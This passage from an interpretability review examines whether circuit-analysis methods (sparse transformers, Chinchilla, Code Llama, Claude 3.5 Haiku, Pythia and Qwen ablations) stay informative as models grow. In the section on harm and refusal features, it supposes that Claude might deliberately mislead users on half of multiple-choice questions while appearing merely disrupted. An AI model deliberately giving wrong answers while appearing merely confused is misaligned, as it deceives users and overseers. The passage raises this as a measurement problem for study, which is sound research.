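This result supports the view that mechanisms carry over from small models to large ones more strongly than finding the same circuit twice would. Researchers first found the circuit in a small model, and it helped explain a larger model's mistakes on a different task, which the small model does badly. But the two tasks are closely related, since both require the model to pick one item from a list in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially nothing in common with the IOI circuit. The repaired model also differs from the model as trained, which had most of the right parts for Colored Objects but didn't use them properly.

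### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers to have small circuits from the start by forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many places the way neurons in ordinary (dense) models do.

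The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small, handwritten tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must end a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In a third, it must decide whether a variable is a set or a string, which it can tell only from the line that created the variable.

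For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which a model gets if it gives the right answer a probability of about 86% each time. The search learns which nodes to keep and freezes the others at their average activity over the training data. A node is much smaller than an attention head. It is a single neuron, a single channel inside a head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the running total. An edge is one nonzero weight. The measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

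The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well, as measured by pretraining loss. They were also necessary for the tasks, since ablating only their nodes made performance collapse.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and is simple enough to describe completely. First, an MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is there and is positive for both kinds of mark. The other indicates which kind it is and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Then an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The model writes a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

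Few explanations of a language model's behaviour are as complete as this, but closing a string is a very simple task. Gao and colleagues analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. Even these three differed in how hard they seemed to explain. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could work out this circuit without examples of the task. They thought this would be difficult for the other two circuits. The components that track a variable's type have 100 connections, and those that count brackets have 283, plus another 1,217 if some minor parts are included. This suggests that harder tasks take more effort to explain, but three tasks across two models can't establish it.

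Understanding the bracket circuit let Gao and colleagues predict some of the model's errors. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They realised that a long list should dilute this average, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both kinds of input caused errors, and the long lists did so even in the complete, unpruned model.

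### More capability overall, the same easy tasks

Gao and colleagues also report that the trade-off between capability and interpretability improves as models grow. When they made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits for the 20 tasks got smaller. This is the most encouraging fixed-task result on size so far, but "size" has an unusual meaning here, because the wider model has the same number of nonzero weights spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections on average.

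The other two ways of making a model more capable had the opposite effect. Allowing more nonzero weights improved prediction but made the circuits larger, and training on more data generally did the same. Of the three, allowing more nonzero weights is arguably the closest to what happens when a dense model grows. Gao and colleagues say they have not yet found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

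Gao and colleagues also measured capability by the model's loss on Python code of every kind, but interpretability by the size of its circuits on 20 easy tasks. A wider model may predict code better because it has learned to follow a complicated program, and it may use an enormous circuit to do so. Their graph of the trade-off would show the gain in capability but not the size of that circuit. In the notation used earlier, they measured how y changes with N while d stays low. How hard the new abilities are to explain depends on how y changes with d, which the graph leaves out.

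Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, complex behaviour in more capable models will produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated help to understand. They also allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In a comment on leogao's 2025 forum post announcing the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

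Developers also can't simply switch to sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learned mappings between the two. When they edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the mappings to apply the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task worked less well. Both tasks were again easy, and the dense model had only four layers.

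### Replications and extensions in 2026

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories. On two tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and a simplified version of IOI, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes rather than edges, so the sparse models' advantage on the first two tasks doesn't depend on their having fewer connections to count.

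More worryingly, the pruning method can build a circuit for a behaviour by choosing what to remove. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Finding a small circuit therefore doesn't prove that the model works the same way.

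The simplified IOI task shows how this can mislead. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite gender to the second name gives the same answer. Many of the 77 successful circuits relied on the second name in this way, so they failed when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have been matching the pronoun to the first name.

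Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average, which he suspects might have given more faithful circuits. But with nodes frozen at their average, even the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed around 100 nodes. There is stronger evidence for the bracket circuit than for most, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the full model.

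Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether removing weights from a finished model brings the same benefit. The models were vision transformers, which classify images, and each circuit was the part of the model behind its decision for one of 100 classes. Removing 70% of the weights left circuits with about a third as many weights, and removing 90% left about a ninth, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. The circuits had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which took up 15% of all nodes.

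This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who made their models sparse during training, when a model can still reorganise itself. But it shows that counting edges can make a sparse model look simpler than it is. Zhang and Drori both found another source of error in how transformers rescale their activity between layers. After pruning, this rescaling amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Drori's circuits became much larger when he prevented it.

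In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one of Gao and colleagues' models without using the chosen tasks. They sampled single nonzero weights and tested whether a short description could predict where in ordinary code each weight matters. About 15% of the weights passed their strictest test, compared with 0.4% in the smallest Pythia model. Sparse training therefore seems to help interpretability beyond the 20 tasks, but most of the sparse model's weights still had no short description that passed that test.

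## Case studies of tasks that only larger models can do

Researchers who study an ability that small models lack have to examine a larger model alone. The best-known early attempt is the 2023 Chinchilla study, in which Lieberum and colleagues tested whether techniques developed on models like GPT-2 small still worked in a model with about 600 times as many parameters.

"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" tested three Chinchilla models on MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. It scored the models on whether they chose the letter of the right answer and, separately, on whether they chose the answer's text. Guessing would give 25%.

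| Chinchilla model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The seven-billion-parameter model apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it to choose the right letter. To check this, the researchers wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller models had the same loss as a model that gives each letter a probability of 25%, so they had learned to answer with A, B, C or D but not how to choose among them.

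### Finding 45 components out of 5,200

The largest Chinchilla model has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP. Since every component adds its output to a running total, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the logit of the correct letter, compared with the average of the four letters. Over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of those in the model, supplied 80% of the positive direct effect.

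A component's direct effect excludes its influence through later components. So the researchers also ran the model on one question while replacing a component's output with its output on a second question, and measured how far the answer moved towards the second question's letter. When they replaced the outputs of the 45 components all at once, the model recovered most of its usual accuracy on the second question.

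Replacing one component at a time gave messier results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain satisfactorily. When the right answer was B, almost all of the 45 components appeared to lower B's score, and the researchers didn't know why.

The heads fall into groups based on where each one attends from the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. Other heads attend about equally to all four labels, or mostly to one particular letter whatever the answer is. A few late heads seem to amplify information already present. A head that always favours the same letter can't solve the task by itself, so the model's good score probably comes from a mixture of general and rather crude parts.

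The "correct letter" heads depend on earlier "content gatherer" heads, which carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues did not study how the model determines which answer is right, deliberately leaving knowledge retrieval to later work.

### What the correct letter heads respond to

An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* at each earlier position, then copies a *value* from the positions whose keys match best. In Chinchilla, queries, keys and values are each lists of 128 numbers. Using 1,024 questions, Lieberum and colleagues found that they could reduce each to three dimensions without substantially reducing what the correct letter heads contributed. In the three-dimensional space of one typical head, the keys form four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter, and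 the query points towards the cluster for the right answer.

Any four points fit into three dimensions once you subtract their average, so a head needs no more than three to tell four labels apart. The finding that the other dimensions hardly mattered for these questions is more informative than the number three itself.

The researchers guessed that the clusters stood for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the options, or dropping the sentence that introduces the question, made no significant difference. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly to begin with, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute.

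The heads therefore seem to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues summarised how the heads work in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its labels were correct only to a first approximation. The simple explanation would have looked complete on ordinary exam questions, and its gaps became visible only with the unusual answer labels.

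The same heads may also serve other functions in ordinary text, which the study didn't examine. When Anthropic introduced HeadVis, a tool for visualising attention heads, it noted that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on one task's dataset.

### A rare skill, not necessarily a complex one

MMLU is a hard exam, but Lieberum and colleagues kept only six topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, assuming that the circuit would be easier to find there. They simplified the task further by studying only how the model turns a chosen answer into a letter, a matching exercise that a few lines of code could do. So the questions were fairly easy for the largest model, even though the smaller ones failed them.

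In a footnote, the researchers suggest that the smaller models probably failed at this simple task because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, rather than because the skill is hard for networks to learn. Later models support this explanation. Qwen-2.5 0.5B is good at picking the letter of the correct answer with about half as many parameters as the smallest Chinchilla model, and its training data presumably contained many more questions of this kind.

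A task that only larger models can do may therefore be simple, and the smaller models' failure isn't evidence that its difficulty, d, is high. So the Chinchilla result is good evidence that circuit analysis can work on a very large network, but only weak evidence that it can work on a complicated computation.

Researchers haven't settled on a mechanism even for picking letters. A forum post about the Llama 3 models argues, in the words of its title, that *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*. It compares prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first. But the post relies on a list of heads with large direct effects, and it acknowledges that a circuit based on correct answer features might work through indirect effects, or through the same heads as the circuit it favours.

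### A thousand connections in Code Llama

The Chinchilla analysis took a lot of manual work. By 2023, automated methods for finding circuits had mostly dealt with models about the size of GPT-2. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues applied an automated method to a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama.

The method gives every edge between components an adjustable number from 0 to 1. An edge set to 1 carries its normal signal, while an edge set to 0 carries the signal from an altered example with a different answer. Training adjusts all the numbers together so that the circuit reproduces the full model's probabilities with as few edges as possible. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. For Code Llama, this took 32 high-end graphics processors.

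The task was to decide whether a logical expression such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)" is true or false. Each expression had three to six truth values, with brackets nested up to three deep. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction and another using prompts with three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
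|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.5% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.25% |

Each circuit used less than 0.04% of the full model's edges and came within three percentage points of its accuracy. But the instruction circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the expressions, so comparing accuracies alone makes the match look closer than it is.

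The two circuits share 653 edges, more than 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism accounts for much of the performance with either prompt. It can't account for all of it, because accuracy with examples falls from 87.25% to 68.25% when only the shared edges remain.

Nobody has yet explained how these edges evaluate an expression. The researchers closely examined one small region of the circuit, formed a conjecture, and left a full interpretation to future work. They know which thousand or so edges matter, but not whether the model starts with the innermost brackets, as a person might. There is also more to explain than the number of edges suggests, because each edge connects whole heads or MLPs and can carry much more information than one of the individual weights that Gao and colleagues counted in their sparse models.

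Bhaskar and colleagues present the study as an example of how to investigate behaviour that emerges only in large models. However, they compare two prompts given to one model, so the study doesn't show whether a smaller model that could evaluate the expressions would need more or fewer edges.

### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads and MLPs are awkward units of analysis because each can do several unrelated jobs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) instead uses features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight commercial model and did not publish its parameter count.

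The researchers first trained a "replacement model" whose 30 million features imitate what Claude's MLPs do. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then calculated how strongly each active feature influences the others and the output, which gives an *attribution graph*. They removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, develops the technique on an 18-layer model.

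The graph describes the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing the same features inside Claude itself.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the mechanism.

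Hanna and Ameisen report a similar circuit in Gemma-2 2B, so this task isn't limited to larger models. Planning a rhyme is a better candidate. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for a word the researchers chose made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time.

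Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of such planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it may appear only in larger models. But the models in the two studies differ in family and training data as well as size. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether Claude doesn't always plan or the replacement model lacks the right features.

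Their work on addition bears on whether simple tasks can stand in for hard ones. When Claude adds 36 and 59, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" helps it reach a sum ending in 5. The same feature is also active in much less obvious places. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Claude predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded.

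So a part that researchers found on an easy task also appears in harder ones, as those who favour simple tasks would hope. But to predict the year, Claude must first recognise that the citation calls for addition and work out which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave these steps, which make the task hard, to future research.

### Its one comparison with a smaller model

Lindsey and colleagues report one difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model. They gave both models the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active. For each pair of languages, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku, especially when one of the two languages was Chinese. If a larger model uses the same features for several languages, one explanation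 can cover behavior that might otherwise need a separate explanation for each language.

This comparison was possible because both models got the same texts, as in a fixed-task study. It covers only two models, though, and the overlap may partly depend on how finely each model's set of features divides up concepts. It also measures how widely features apply, not whether the circuits that use them are easier to explain.

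### A satisfying account for one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The 25% success rate is an informal estimate from prompts the researchers chose themselves, so it doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of Claude. There is also no comparable estimate for a smaller model, so the rate doesn't show whether larger models are harder to interpret, easier, or neither. If the same people tried the same prompts on two models of different sizes, the difference in success rate would be a useful fixed-task result.

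When the method works on a prompt, a trained researcher usually gets the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer. But the failures matter more for safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because their method could easily have missed the problem.

### Later work on larger models

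The graphs of March 2025 took Claude's attention patterns as given, so they couldn't explain why a head attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain this. A few months later, a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used similar interactions to return to multiple-choice questions, this time with a behaviour that matters for safety.

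Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting the user meant to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the fall to features for harm and refusal, which together stop the relevant attention heads from attending to the letter of the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

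A model must be able to pick letters to withhold an answer in this way, so the smaller Chinchilla models could not have done it. The score is close to the 50% expected by chance, which would be more consistent with a disrupted choice of letter than with always giving the wrong letter on purpose. But Claude would also score about 50% if it deliberately misled the user on half of the questions and answered the rest correctly, so accuracy alone can't distinguish disruption from deliberate deception.

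Several papers from 2026 reduce the work needed for circuit tracing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's MLP neurons can describe its computation about as sparsely as specially trained features, and built a tracing method on those neurons. *ADAG* (2026) automatically describes attribution graphs in Llama 3.1 8B and repeats some analyses on Qwen3 32B. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model groups the features, which people used to do by hand. It recovered the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

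Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs for passages from Wikipedia and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This lets researchers study far more behaviour than before, but they haven't yet moved on to much harder tasks. Both *ADAG* and Patel and colleagues still use the capitals question as a main test.

Other researchers have not traced whole circuits. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to find a set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that can be active without Claude writing the word. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) announced an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Such a lens can show that a model represents "Texas" before it answers "Austin", but a circuit would also have to show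 which components derived Texas from Dallas.

Two of the teams behind these case studies now put less effort into complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. Neel Nanda and János Kramár worked on both that paper and the Chinchilla study. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

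One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It is therefore becoming more important to understand hard computations inside large models, while these teams concentrate on methods that can help before anyone fully understands those computations.

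*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons why circuit analysis may get harder above 70 billion parameters. Components can combine across layers in many more ways, superposition may be more severe, and each output may depend on so many heads that it is hard to attribute it to any one of them. All three are plausible, but the case studies don't measure any of them across model sizes.

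### Why the cases don't add up to a trend

It is tempting to line up the circuits from different studies by the size of the model.

| Model | What the researchers kept | Share | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 26 of 144 attention heads | 18% | 87% of the margin on IOI |
| Code Llama 13B | 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges | 0.03% | 79.25% accuracy on logical expressions, against 82% for the full model |
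| Chinchilla 70B | 45 of 5,200 heads and MLPs | 0.9% | 80% of the positive direct effect on the right letter |

The circuits in both larger models take up a much smaller share of the network than the one in GPT-2 small. But the studies differ in task, in what the researchers counted and in how much of the behaviour the circuit had to reproduce. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small cover IOI from beginning to end, whereas the 45 components in Chinchilla cover only the last steps of answering a question. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in share, if any, is due to model size.

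Each case shows that a method can work at a certain model size, which wasn't obvious in advance. Circuit analysis might have failed altogether at 70 billion parameters. In Chinchilla and Code Llama, though, the methods worked much better for finding the important components than for explaining them. Testing whether explaining them gets harder with size would require a smaller model that can do the same task.

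For some tasks, researchers could train a smaller model to succeed. If the smaller Chinchilla models failed only because they were trained on too few multiple-choice questions, training them on more should give them the skill. Researchers could then compare how all three sizes pick the answer letter, but the study would then be a fixed-task comparison of a simple skill.

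## One experiment that used both designs

Venkatesh's *Architecture, Not Scale*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, is unusual in giving the same models both kinds of task. Venkatesh studied factual recall in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models, and tested each model on two sets of facts: those that all three models in its family know, and all those that the model itself knows.

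The facts came from a pool of 493 in ten areas, from geography to mythology. Each is a sentence without its last word, such as "The capital of France is", and each answer is a single token, so the correct answer to "The author of 1984 is" is just "George". Venkatesh counted the attention heads that had to be ablated to reduce accuracy by 80%. Since a model initially completes every prompt in its set correctly, this reduction leaves it with about a fifth of them right.

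| Model | Attention heads | Facts it knows | Heads ablated, shared facts | Heads ablated, its own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 265 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 357 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 267 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 299 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 330 | 1 | 1 |

The Pythia models have 84 facts in common and the Qwen2.5 models have 230.

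Pythia shows no steady trend on the shared facts. The count falls from 135 to 50 and then nearly doubles, so the largest model looks harder to interpret than the middle one. The results on each model's own facts alone would suggest that recall gets far simpler with size, and that it depends on just four heads in the largest model. The Qwen2.5 rows suggest that size makes no difference.

When the task is fixed, the number of heads rises by 43 from the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Switching from shared facts to each model's own facts lowers the number by 14 in the smaller model and by 89 in the larger one, which turns the rise into a fall of 32. This reversal goes the opposite way from the one in the invented example because harder facts appear to need fewer heads here.

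As a share of all the heads in each model, the ablated heads decline on both sets of facts. On the shared facts, they make up 94%, 13% and 9% of the heads in the three Pythia models. On each model's own facts, they make up 94%, 9% and 0.4%. The two trends therefore differ in direction only when measured by the number of ablated heads, but they differ in steepness by either measure.

### What the two sets of facts contain

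The weakest model limits the size of the shared set. Pythia 160M gets only 91 of the 493 facts right, and Venkatesh compared all three models on 84 of these. Those 84 are less than a quarter of the facts the largest Pythia model gets right.

The smallest model gets the other seven facts right, but at least one larger model gets each of them wrong. In Qwen2.5 there are 37 such facts. Some of the "known" facts may therefore be lucky guesses, or answers that need little knowledge. After "The FIFA World Cup is held every", a model could reasonably guess "four" from the last word or two alone. It could keep making guesses like this after losing most of its attention heads. This may be one reason why 135 of the smallest model's 144 heads (94%) had to be removed, which is too many to sensibly call a circuit for recalling facts.

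The sets of each model's own facts are only loosely capability-matched. Every model has 100% accuracy on its own set, and larger models' sets can include facts that smaller models get wrong, but every set also includes all the shared facts. The largest Pythia model's set therefore combines the 84 easy shared facts with 273 others, most of them presumably harder.

### Fragile facts or simple circuits

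The number of ablations needed to break a behaviour can differ from the number of parts that produce it. A model may lose a fact after a few ablations because only a few heads were involved, or because it scored the right answer only slightly above the alternatives before any ablation.

The margins in the paper suggest that the second explanation matters a great deal.

| Pythia model | Facts | Average margin | Heads ablated |
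|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 84 shared | 1.20 | 50 |
| 1.4B | 265 of its own | 1.01 | 36 |
| 6.9B | 84 shared | 1.10 | 93 |
| 6.9B | 357 of its own | 0.65 | 4 |

In both models, the set with the smaller margin breaks sooner. Excluding the shared facts from the larger model's averages leaves an average margin of about 0.51 for the other 273 facts. At that margin, the right answer is only about 1.7 times as probable as its competitor, compared with three times for the shared facts.

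*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) similarly reports that removing weights from image classifiers did the most harm on rare examples and on those that both people and models find hard to classify. This does not imply that the classifiers had simpler mechanisms for the hard images.

The Pythia figures also allow a crude comparison at equal margins. A straight line between the smaller model's two results gives about 43 ablations at a margin of 1.10, the larger model's margin on the shared facts. The larger model needed 93, about twice as many, but they make up a similar share of its heads (9%, against 11% in the smaller model). The line is based on only two points, and the facts aren't the same, but this comparison shows no sign of a collapse to four heads.

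Venkatesh also lists the highest-scoring head in each condition. For the largest Pythia model's own facts, that head is in layer 4 and scores 0.655. If the score is the fall in margin when the head is ablated, as in the paper's IOI experiment, ablating this head would remove the model's entire average margin on those facts. For the shared facts, the top head is in layer 16 and scores 0.827, and ablating it would leave about a quarter of the margin.

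The model may use different heads for hard and easy facts. But the layer-4 head could also matter equally for both sets and still rank first only on the harder one. To distinguish these explanations, we would also need that head's score on the shared facts.

### One head in Qwen2.5

The Qwen2.5 models could hardly have shown a fall, because a count of one can't get any lower. Venkatesh concludes that their circuits are stable across easy and hard facts, but the test was also less demanding than the one for Pythia. The shared facts make up 70% of those the largest Qwen2.5 model can recall, so its two sets of facts are much more alike than Pythia's.

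The paper's text reports eight ablations for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but its table reports one. The discrepancy affects the abstract's claim of a "discrete phase transition" in which recall collapses to a single bottleneck above a certain size. The count drops to one only if the figure of eight is correct. In the table, the count is one at every size, which shows no transition.

One ablation also may not remove the same thing in both families. In Pythia's standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, whereas Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared set disables all the heads that use it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the 12 heads in each layer form two groups of six, and the five highest-scoring heads for IOI all belong to one group. If "one head" means one shared set, a single ablation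 removes six heads in this model and seven in the largest Qwen2.5 model. That is still far fewer than Pythia needed in most conditions, though more than the four in the largest Pythia model.

The location of the damage is more troubling, because on IOI the five highest-scoring heads in both of the larger Qwen2.5 models are in the first layer, where a fault can affect every later layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and tested the models on a million tokens of ordinary text. Deleting a middle layer usually changed little, but deleting the first was catastrophic. They see this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers.

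Pythia also depends on its first layer, so that result can't explain why Qwen2.5 is so much more sensitive to losing a head. But there are signs that Qwen models have a special weakness. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each attention layer changes the information passing through it. Several early layers stood out in Mistral and Llama models, but only the first did in two Qwen-3 models.

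There is a likely cause for the Qwen2 family, which includes Qwen2.5. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, Jian Zhang (2026) stored the keys and values of reasoning models from this family with 8 bits per number instead of 16, and the models' performance collapsed. Keeping only the first layer at 16 bits prevented the collapse. Earlier researchers had traced unusually large keys in such models to a constant that Qwen models add to their keys, and Zhang found that this constant accounts for almost all of the average key in the first layer. A model with the same reasoning training but a Llama base, which has no such constant, didn't collapse. Llama also uses grouped-query attention, so this weakness comes from something else in Qwen's design.

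These studies raise the serious possibility that Venkatesh's ablations broke the models in general, though they don't prove it, because rounding numbers isn't the same as ablating a head. If ablating one head left a model unable to write a sensible sentence, the model would also fail to recall facts, and the count would be one however complicated its recall was.

General damage is a problem for other circuit studies too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second circuit-finding method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many of the same MLPs, so damaging one usually meant damaging the others.

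### Attention design or model family

Venkatesh's main claim is that attention design predicts the shape of circuits better than parameter count does. The results of the IOI and induction experiments agree with those of the experiment on facts. In all three Pythia models, the top heads for IOI are spread over several layers, while in each Qwen2.5 model the top five are in a single layer, which is the last layer in the smallest model and the first in the other two.

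The induction test repeats random sequences of tokens and measures how strongly each head attends to the token that should come next. Pythia 160M has one dominant head, but the number of high-scoring heads grows with size, and no layer stands out in the larger models. In Qwen2.5, the high-scoring heads cluster in the middle and later layers, and the largest model has fewer of them than Pythia 6.9B. A head can attend to a token without affecting the answer, so this is weaker evidence than an ablation. Still, both tasks are fixed across sizes, and the growing spread of high-scoring heads in Pythia is consistent with the larger circuits that Tigges and colleagues found in the same family.

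The two families do seem to differ. But their training data, training method, tokens and prompts differ as well as their attention design, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate architecture from training. Size and task also matter, since the count for facts ranges from 4 to 135 within Pythia, where the attention design is constant.

An earlier study gives a reason to doubt that grouped-query attention is responsible. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in 17 models by blocking the output of either the attention heads or the MLPs, five layers at a time. Blocking early MLPs seriously damaged recall in most GPT-style models and in the Llama models with one and eight billion parameters. In most Qwen2.5 models, blocking early attention seriously damaged recall as well. The Llama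 models also use grouped-query attention, so Choe and colleagues conclude that the type of attention alone can't explain the pattern. However, one three-billion-parameter Llama model behaved more like Qwen2.5, so a simple rule based on model family is doubtful too.

This result also affects what a count of heads can show, because ablating heads leaves the MLPs in place. If a model recalls most facts in its MLPs, it might keep answering after losing many heads, even if the mechanism in the MLPs is simple. Part of the gap between Pythia and Qwen2.5 could come from where each model recalls facts, although Choe and colleagues didn't test Pythia.

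Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, found a similar divide on a different task. They asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", and every model got at least 98% of them right. In four Qwen models, one or two attention heads in the middle or later layers seemed to produce the signal for "greater than". In Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B, the signal was already present before the highest-scoring head, and the researchers concluded that many components contribute. All six models use grouped-query attention, so that can't explain the difference.

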